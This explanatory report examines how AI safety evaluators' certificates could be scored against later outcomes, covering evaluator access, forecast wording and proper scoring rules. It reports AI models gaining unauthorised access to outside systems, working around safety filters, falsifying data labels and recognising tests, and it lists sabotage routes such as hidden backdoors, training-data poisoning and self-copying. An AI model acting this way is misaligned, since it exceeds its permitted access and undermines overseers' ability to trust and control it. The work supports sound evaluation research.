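# Track records for AI safety evaluators: scoring safety certifications against later outcomes

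## What AI safety evaluators do and what a track record would be

AI safety evaluators test AI systems, and the protections around them, to judge how likely the systems are to cause serious harm. Most of their work is on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, built by a handful of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users, and for gaps in the filters and monitoring around the model.

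An evaluator, broadly, is anyone who judges a system's safety for others to rely on, including a developer's own staff and outside testers, auditors and forecasters. Evaluators usually conclude with a statement, for instance that the risk is low or that the model is below some dangerous level of ability, and developers, customers and governments act on it. Hardly anyone later compares the statement with what happened.

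### Who evaluates, with what access, and who pays

AI developers run most safety evaluations themselves. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with stricter and looser safeguards) reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the usual process. An internal team first assesses whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If it has, the team assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders may check that work, study the same question with their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks.

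The best-known outside testers are small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on course to lose control of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research focuses on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release to see whether they can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they can act autonomously and how strong their safeguards are. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models a simulated job as a research assistant inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,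 part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Commercial auditors make up the rest of the field. The Frontier Model Forum's members say that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

Outside evaluators usually see much less than a company's own staff do. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model with its written reasoning visible, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them, according to *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's model-by-model list of findings. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is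 too late for problems that start while a company is training a model or using it internally.

Reviews of documents can go deeper. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but let the review appear, and METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information.

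METR is funded by donations, some from the UK institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts a significant amount of free model use from them. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission) in January 2026, citing fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build monitoring products at the same time (Apollo Research, 2026). Government institutes use public money. Commercial auditors are normally paid by the companies they audit, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on those companies.

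### What they state at the end

Anthropic's system card of 1 September 2026 contains several typical verdicts. One is that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the "CB-2" threshold, which applies to a model that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reached this verdict because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only specialists would catch. The company said it holds the verdict with some uncertainty.

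Anthropic's verdict on a lower threshold, help with weapons that already exist, depends on safeguards. It assumes that the model is capable enough to give this help, and relies on automatic filters, restricted access, a bounty programme for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, it judges the catastrophic risk to be "low, but still not negligible".

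The broadest verdict covers what Anthropic calls alignment risk, the danger that a model's own misdirected actions lead to catastrophe. In its June 2026 system card for the preceding model, Anthropic rated this risk "very low". In September it rated the risk "low rather than very low". By then it had disclosed incidents in which its models got into outside parties' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic still thought its arguments "likely" supported the older rating and had moved to the higher one because of uncertainty. Neither rating comes with a number, so an outsider cannot tell how far the company's estimate moved.

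Another type of statement is that a developer followed its own safety framework, the published policy in which it says what it will test and when it will hold back. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check this. Readers can easily see such a finding where there is none. The summary of the September card describes METR's results as consistent with Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research, but METR stated in a footnote to those results that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. METR reached a narrower and more concrete conclusion, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

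Even within one organisation, Apollo Research, verdicts have taken different forms. In December 2025 Apollo judged GPT-5.2 "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming". For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, in 2026, it reported only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison, which could be true even if all of them were dangerous. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor. But in 41–51% of samples its output also mentioned that it might be under test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

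### Certificates, outcomes and exposure

A *certificate* is an evaluator's statement that a system, or a developer's safeguards, meet a stated level of safety. Few evaluators would use the word for what they write, but Anthropic's three verdicts and Apollo's verdict on GPT-5.2 fit the definition, while the 0.17% figure does not. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is the broader judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim. A certificate is a kind of assessment. Apollo's statement on Astra is also an assessment, but in it Apollo declined to issue a certificate.

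An *outcome* is what people later observe about the harm or behaviour that the certificate spoke of. The observing matters as much as the event. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system during a test. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and disclosed three incidents on 30 July, but that search missed a set of transcripts, and the January case came to light only in August. Nobody assessing Opus 4.6 in the spring could have counted it. (It was also nowhere near a catastrophe, so it does not show that a "very low" rating for catastrophic risk was wrong.)

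An evaluator's *track record* consists of its past certificates, their outcomes, and a rule for scoring how well the two match. Apollo's page is perhaps the nearest thing to the list of certificates. It has eighteen entries, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Each entry has a date and a finding, but the page has no column for what happened afterwards.

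Interpreting such a record requires the *base rate*, which is how often the harm occurs among comparable systems. If two in every hundred comparable models cause a serious incident in their first year, an evaluator who passes every model without examining it will be right 98% of the time, so that accuracy is not evidence of skill.

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which the harm could have occurred, measured in conversations, months of deployment or some other unit. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and caught it working around safety filters or running helper programs with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a trial of 1,000 responses would show no cases about nine times in ten, while ten million responses would contain roughly a thousand. A clean record from worldwide release is therefore much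 stronger evidence than one from a small pilot, even if the certificates have the same wording.

### Sound methods and right answers

Most existing and proposed checks on evaluators concern who they are and how they work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" grade how deeply an auditor looked and how little the auditor took on trust. The best current practice reaches the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar checks on individual assessments, such as rerunning a developer's tests or tracing the argument from evidence to conclusion.

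These checks are useful, partly because they can happen before a release. But an evaluator could pass every one and still be wrong about the systems it approves, and a sloppy evaluator could be right. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing to help standards improve in light of real-world outcomes, but that is a hope for the system as a whole, and such improvement would not by itself show which auditor to believe.

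A May 2026 review shows that an evaluator can find a safety argument inadequate and still accept its conclusion. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the evidence inadequate, since it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

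In its March review of sabotage risk, METR also used later events as evidence about the model. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and said it would have been less confident had the model not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. METR complained of a relative lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could perform. A track record would use later events as evidence about whoever made the original judgement, too.

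### Certification and the demand for it

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before its change of name, UK AISI warned against treating test results as certificates. It called the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning confident assurance that a system is safe, and described its tests as a snapshot of capabilities and weaknesses. One reason was that testers cannot be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do, since users may later find better prompts or attach new tools. Another was that poor performance in one area of cyber offence does not imply poor performance in another. Finally, nobody yet knew how well the quick automated tests predict the results of slower and more expensive ones.

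Some of those difficulties have since got worse, as Apollo's experience with Astra suggests, but demand for outside judgement has grown a great deal. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko reported that month in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that giving evaluators desks inside the company was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

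The first such arrangements followed within weeks, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. The nonprofit lab Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

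These evaluators will make more statements about safety, based on better access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) already proposes to organise the work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Nobody has settled whether anyone could score the evaluators' own claims against later events, or whether the score would be meaningful given how few evaluators and systems there are and how rare the harms are.

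## Turning a safety certificate into a forecast that can be scored

A certificate can be scored only if people can agree afterwards on whether it came true. A verdict such as "very low" risk is too vague for this because it leaves open what would count as a failure. A scorable forecast specifies an event, how severe it must be to count, the period the forecast covers, and the event's probability as a number. It also specifies the exposure (how much use the system will get) and the conditions of deployment, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. Finally, it needs a *resolution rule*, which states in advance which event, period and source will decide whether the forecast came true.

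### Rewriting a published conclusion

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would take "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" to be "very low but not negligible". This conclusion is a good example to turn into a forecast because Anthropic was fairly specific about what it meant. It defined sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. It listed eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself to outside computers. It excluded cases where people who intend harm play a central role. But it gave no probability, time period or rule for deciding whether the conclusion proved correct, so the figures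 below are only illustrations.

Defining the event takes the most work. Anthropic's wording covers both an act of sabotage and the catastrophe that might follow, possibly years later. One confirmed case of the model quietly corrupting safety research counts against the evaluator if the forecast is about sabotage, even if nobody gets hurt, but is only a warning if the forecast is about the catastrophe. The evaluator must also decide whether accidents count. Anthropic's February definition included a model altering research results "inadvertently". By August the company had excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's "low" rating in August was therefore about a somewhat different event from its "very low" rating in February.

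"Catastrophic" needs a threshold. California's frontier AI law sets one at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An evaluator who adopts this threshold will count an accident that kills 60 people but not one that kills 40. The threshold is arbitrary, but adopting it stops anyone from changing it later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months after the sabotage report, refers to "significantly harmful outcomes" instead of catastrophic ones, which sounds like a lower threshold.

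Sabotage can take effect slowly, for example through a later model trained on poisoned data, so the forecast needs one deadline for the model's action and a later one for the harm. Once both are fixed, the evaluator can't defend a failure by saying the judgement was right when it was made. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that four large developers use internally, has an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. This window shows which weeks METR assessed, but not how long the conclusions should hold.

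Anthropic explained why deployment conditions matter. It considered serious sabotage very unlikely from an unreliable model whose work people closely review, and "highly plausible" from models that did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. An evaluator who writes down the assumed safeguards is committed to the forecast while those safeguards are running. Exposure is harder to estimate, because Anthropic knew how its own staff used the model but knew less about its use elsewhere, including by governments and rival developers. If the evaluator assumes 100 million hours of use and customers use the model for a billion, whoever scores the forecast needs a rule for adjusting it.

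Then come the number and the rule for deciding. The April update has a section on observations that could change Anthropic's assessment. That is a step towards a resolution rule, although it leaves Anthropic as the judge. With everything filled in, the conclusion might read as follows:

> There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that, within a year of release, Claude Opus 4.6 will take a harmful action that no human intended and that leads, by February 2029, to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The incident counts only if it would probably not have happened without that action. The forecast assumes that Anthropic's February 2026 monitoring and security measures are in force and that the model does up to 100 million hours of agent work across all users. Three named outside investigators will decide the outcome by August 2029, using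 company logs and public incident reports. If the logs no longer exist, they will record the forecast as unresolved.

This forecast is clumsier than the original judgement and covers less, since it would not count a catastrophe in 2030. Anthropic could reasonably object that its judgement covered every way sabotage might end badly. An evaluator can publish both, but only the narrow forecast can go into a track record.

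### What readers take "very low" to mean

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that in March 1951 American intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had read the phrase as much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

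Kent's remedy was a short table that matched phrases to probabilities. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted it, and one said it gave language a bogus precision. The objection partly holds for AI, where nobody has the data to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 3,000 risk. For such cases, Kent advised calling the event "possible" and giving no odds, much as Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

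Kent's table would not help much with catastrophes because it has no phrase for a probability as low as 1 in 1,000. Its lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", means about 7%, give or take 5 points. The current American intelligence standard defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, and most people would not board an aircraft with even a 5% chance of crashing.

Later research found the same spread among other readers. Wark surveyed intelligence staff for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they mostly agreed on "probable" but disagreed widely on other terms. In medicine, the review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies that asked people to put numbers on such words. On average, participants took "rare" to mean a 10% risk, whereas European drug leaflets use it for side effects in fewer than one patient in 1,000. More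 than 5,000 people have taken Kucharski's online quiz, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and they also differed widely over the same phrases.

Readers are more likely to interpret a probability term as intended when the number appears next to it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested 924 people on statements that used the American intelligence terms. Their interpretations matched the official ranges 66% of the time when the range followed the term in brackets, and 32% of the time when it was left out. The order may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites experiments in which "unlikely [20% chance]" pushed readers towards outcomes at or beyond the extreme of the range, while "20% chance [unlikely]" did not.

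AI developers' risk reports have all these problems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026) repeated the phrase in its March review of Anthropic's February report. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether METR and Anthropic agreed on the risk or, like Kent's colleagues, only on the words. In the summary of its June system card, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", although its rating at the time was "very low", a difference that became news two months later.

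According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report defined the risk from misalignment as total expected harm, and broke it down into the chance that misalignment occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm is a sensible measure, but it is hard to score as a forecast because a "low" value could mean a tiny chance of an enormous disaster or a larger chance of a smaller one, and those forecasts would resolve differently. Anthropic also described the parts in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", so readers can't multiply them to calculate the total.

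### Four claims that sound alike

Developers and evaluators make four kinds of statement about safety, and readers often treat them as the same.

"The developer followed its framework" is a claim about past conduct. An auditor can check it using documents and interviews, and a later investigation can show that the auditor missed a breach. Auditors can therefore build a track record on such claims, but it wouldn't measure whether the framework was strict enough. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic's newer threshold for novel biological weapons misses other routes because it focuses on replacing scarce experts. He expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

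Later experiments can test a capability claim such as "the model cannot do X". One success refutes it, provided that the evaluator specified X and the tools and effort allowed. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposed a quicker way to score such claims. A regulator would take the developer's existing test results, build a wider set of tests and describe them to the developer. Without running these tests, the developer would predict whether the model would succeed at each. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand how its test results generalise. Chan concedes that running the extra tests without asking for predictions might be simpler. That would reveal more about the model, but it would not measure how well the people judging the model can predict its behaviour.

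"Harm X will not occur" is a forecast, so it needs all the parts of the rewritten example. Taken literally, it gives the harm a probability of zero. Few evaluators believe that, so they should state their actual probability. The forecast can come true even if the model is dangerous, because safeguards hold or nobody tries to misuse the model. Anthropic's verdict on existing weapons relies on safeguards in this way.

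"The risk is acceptable" combines a forecast with a value judgement. Two evaluators can agree on a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and disagree about whether to accept it, because they weigh the benefits differently or one cares more about the people who would bear the harm. The judgement can also depend on what the risk is compared with. In August, Anthropic assessed both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. The added risk can be small when the absolute risk is not. Only the forecast can be scored, and only if the evaluator states it separately.

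### Why passing a test is weak evidence of safety

A test can show that a model is able to break into computers, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, while a certificate that the model is below a dangerous level of ability needs an upper bound.

A model's test score can depend heavily on the software it is given to work with. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one published test. Other researchers gave the same model better software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A certificate based on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

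For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think an upper bound is possible in principle, because evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. Evaluators can have advantages here, such as access to a version without safety training. It is harder to set a bound for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester discovered or deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluation methods cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities.

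An evaluator probably can't guarantee an upper bound on a model's performance, but can still give a probability that nobody will get more than a stated level of performance out of it within a year. Evaluators can use jumps like the one from 5% to 71% to judge how much room to leave for improvement, and later testers can check whether they left enough.

Even a well-measured failure rate is not a probability of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates and only 36 distinguished levels of severity. The paper suggests multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by how often real users make it. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, roughly a twofold difference.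 Hateful requests are also nearly three times as common in real conversations, so the estimated failure rates in use are about 11 and 69 per million queries, a sixfold difference.

### A capability claim tested in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology. It was a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial.

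Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, 69% against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that the AI group was 1.4 times as likely as the internet group to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

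In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came out. The forecast was that 12% of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial did not rule out because its margin of error on the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

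This matters for judging earlier precautionary ratings. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. That statement described the evidence available at the time, so the trial does not show it was wrong, and a doubling of novices' success remains possible even now. OpenAI used the same reasoning in August 2026 when it slowed a release over cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic had also given a probability that Opus 4 would at least double novices' success in such a trial, the result would be weak evidence about its judgement.

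Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describes a similar choice for people who assess developers. When a developer withholds information, an assessor can assume the worst, which encourages disclosure, or give a best guess, which readers can take at face value. Building a track record requires the best guess, even if assuming the worst is the better basis for action.

The trial also left out many of the obstacles a real attacker would face and many of the advantages one could have. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. But they were beginners, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and it is weak evidence about experts or the much stronger models of late 2026. Because the filters were off, the trial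 also did not test whether developers' safeguards worked.

### Hard cases

If an evaluator certifies a model on condition that the developer fixes a weakness, and the developer never does, it is fair to void the forecast because the situation it covered did not arise. A forecast about a model that is never released would be voided for the same reason. An evaluator who attaches enough conditions might then never be scored. Asking for a second probability, for the case where the developer does nothing, would prevent this. METR recommended further investigations in its March review but did not make its agreement with Anthropic depend on them, so its verdict would stand whether or not they were carried out.

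A safeguard that fails is different from a fix that nobody made, and how to score the failure depends on what the evaluator certified. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters on which its rating for existing chemical and biological weapons partly rested. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and it retroactively worsened the rating. If an evaluator had judged only the model and assumed that the filters worked, the gap would void the forecast. If the evaluator had certified the safeguards, the gap should count as a miss even if no attacker used it, because the certificate was supposed to rule out that failure.

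Developers also change models after release, so a certificate should name the version it covers. New training should end the period of exposure, but any harm before that date should still count. A forecast about public release should, however, include new tools that users attach, because evaluators know that users will do this, as the GPT-4 Turbo example shows. Anthropic relied partly on its experience with Opus 4.5 when it judged Opus 4.6, but warned that this type of argument would not cover all of its future models.

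A misuse certificate exists because of criminals, so an evaluator can't reasonably excuse a failure by blaming the determined criminal who got past the safeguards. The evaluator can, however, state in advance which attackers the certificate covers. If it covers amateurs with a few weeks to spare, it has failed when an amateur breaks the safeguards in that time, but not when a foreign intelligence service does.

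The hardest case is a harm to which the model contributed only a little. Anthropic wrote of actions that "contribute significantly" to a catastrophe and METR of outcomes "substantially enabled" by the model, and an investigator could easily accept one description of a harm and reject the other. A clearer rule is to ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the model, though that is hard to answer in a single case. In the biology trial, five people succeeded with only the internet, and AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely. At that rate, of every 142 successes among people with AI, about 100 would have happened without it and 42, or 30%, would not. An investigator who knew only that a successful attacker had used the model would have to conclude that the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. That conclusion would change only if the model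 more than doubled the chance of success.

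## Scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 has caused no catastrophe by August 2029. The illustrative forecast of 1 in 1,000 then looks good, but a forecast of 1 in 10 would look fairly good too, and a forecast of zero would look perfect. The scoring rule determines how much credit each forecast gets. The choice of rule matters a great deal when harms are rare, because under some rules that seem reasonable, an evaluator does best by understating the risk.

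### The Brier score and the log score

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to score forecasts when *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a rule for scoring probabilities. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about "hedging", in which forecasters predict something other than what they expect to get a better score.

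The *Brier score* of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 5% forecast of harm scores 0.0025 if there is no harm and 0.9025 if there is. To score a whole record, take the average. (Brier's original formula also added the squared error for the event not happening, so its values are twice the modern ones.)

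The main alternative is the *log score*, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln p if the harm occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is again better. The same 5% forecast scores 0.05 if there is no harm and 3.0 if there is. The log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite score.

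Both rules reward honesty, and the proofs are short. Suppose an evaluator believes that the chance of harm is q but is free to state any probability p. The expected Brier score is

> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. The evaluator therefore minimizes its expected penalty by stating q, and stating any other number raises that penalty by the square of the number's distance from q.

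For the log score, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

> (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]

This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected score therefore improves as p rises towards q and worsens beyond it, so the honest report, p = q, again gives the best expected score.

Absolute error, the plain distance between p and y, looks just as sensible, but it fails this test. Its expected value is

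> q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

If evaluators are scored by absolute error, where lower is better, an evaluator who believes the risk is below one half gets the best expected score by reporting zero. For example, an evaluator who believes the risk is 5% expects a score of 0.095 for reporting 5% and 0.05 for reporting 0%. The chance of a serious harm from any one system is nearly always below one half, so evaluators who cared only about their score would certify almost every system as perfectly safe.

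A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if stating anything else gives them a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many strictly proper rules. In 1971, L. J. Savage described what these rules have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a more general version of his result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007).

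When lower scores are better, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events comes from a dome-shaped curve over the line from 0 to 1. The curve's height at each level of belief is the score that an honest forecaster expects. For the Brier score this curve is q(1 − q), which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. The score for stating p comes from the straight line that just touches the dome at p. The line's height at 1 is the score if the harm occurs, and its height at 0 is the score if it does not. Its height at q is the score that someone who believes q should expect from stating p. The dome lies below all the lines that touch it, so the lowest line at q is the one that touches there, and a forecaster who believes q gets the best expected score by stating q.

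Another common way to judge forecasters is to count correct verdicts, treating a forecast as correct if the outcome it rated likelier occurs. Forecasters can't expect to score better by misreporting their beliefs, but they have no incentive to estimate probabilities precisely, since a forecast of 2% scores the same as one of 45%. Gneiting and Raftery class this rule as proper but not strictly proper.

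### Three evaluators and a hundred systems

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, two later cause serious harm. Evaluator A gives every system a 2% chance of causing harm. Evaluator B gives 80 systems a 1% chance and the other 20 a 6% chance, and both harmful systems are among the 20. Evaluator C gives every system a 0% chance.

| Evaluator | Stated chance of harm | Mean Brier score | Mean log score | Mean absolute error |
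|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% for all | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0.0392 |
| B | 1% for 80, 6% for 20 | 0.0184 | 0.075 | 0.0376 |
| C | 0% for all | 0.0200 | infinite | 0.0200 |

Judged by verdicts alone, all three would be right 98% of the time. C has the best absolute error by a wide margin, although it missed both harms and its forecasts gave no information. The two strictly proper rules both rank B first, A second and C third, but they differ enormously in how much worse they rate C. Under the Brier score C is only 2% worse than A, while under the log score C can never recover.

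The Brier score barely penalizes misstating a small risk because the expected penalty is the square of the gap between the believed and stated probabilities, and that gap is tiny when both are small. If an evaluator believes the risk is 1% but states 0.1%, their expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if they had stated 1%, while their expected log score is 25% worse. The Brier penalty would hardly deter an evaluator with any commercial reason to sound reassuring.

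For rare and severe harms, the log score is therefore the better choice. However, one surprise can dominate a long record, and a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the mean score infinite. The scorer can limit this by setting a minimum allowed probability. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, C's mean log score would be 0.184, which is finite but nearly twice as bad as A's. The Brier score is fine for more common events, such as whether an outsider will publicly break a model's safeguards within a month of release. Evaluators and scorers should agree on a rule before the outcomes are known, so that evaluators can't argue afterwards for the rule that favors them, as absolute error would favor C.

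Two harms are too few to rule out luck, so none of this proves that B is a good evaluator. If both had occurred among the other 80 systems, B's Brier score would have been 0.0204, the worst of the three.

### Calibration and discrimination

An evaluator is well *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the systems it gives a 5% chance of causing harm, about 5% later do. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to systems that later cause harm than to those that do not. A forecaster who sorts cases correctly by risk but assigns the wrong probability to each group has good discrimination and poor calibration.

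Evaluator A is perfectly calibrated, since A said 2% and 2% of the systems caused harm. But A's forecasts would tell a regulator nothing about which systems to hold back, and would not help a hospital choose between two of them. Anyone who knows the base rate can match A's calibration without examining any system. As *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out, forecasters can easily be calibrated if their forecasts don't have to be informative. Evaluators can also easily game calibration if they are scored on nothing else.

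A mean Brier score combines the two qualities, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Say that nₖ of the N systems got the probability pₖ, that a fraction oₖ of those systems caused harm, and that the base rate among all N systems was ō. Then

> mean Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

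The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if every group's stated probability matches its observed frequency. The second sum measures discrimination and is large when some groups turn out much more dangerous than others. It is subtracted because discrimination improves the score. The last term is the uncertainty in the events themselves, which no evaluator can change. Murphy called the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution" (unrelated to resolution rules).

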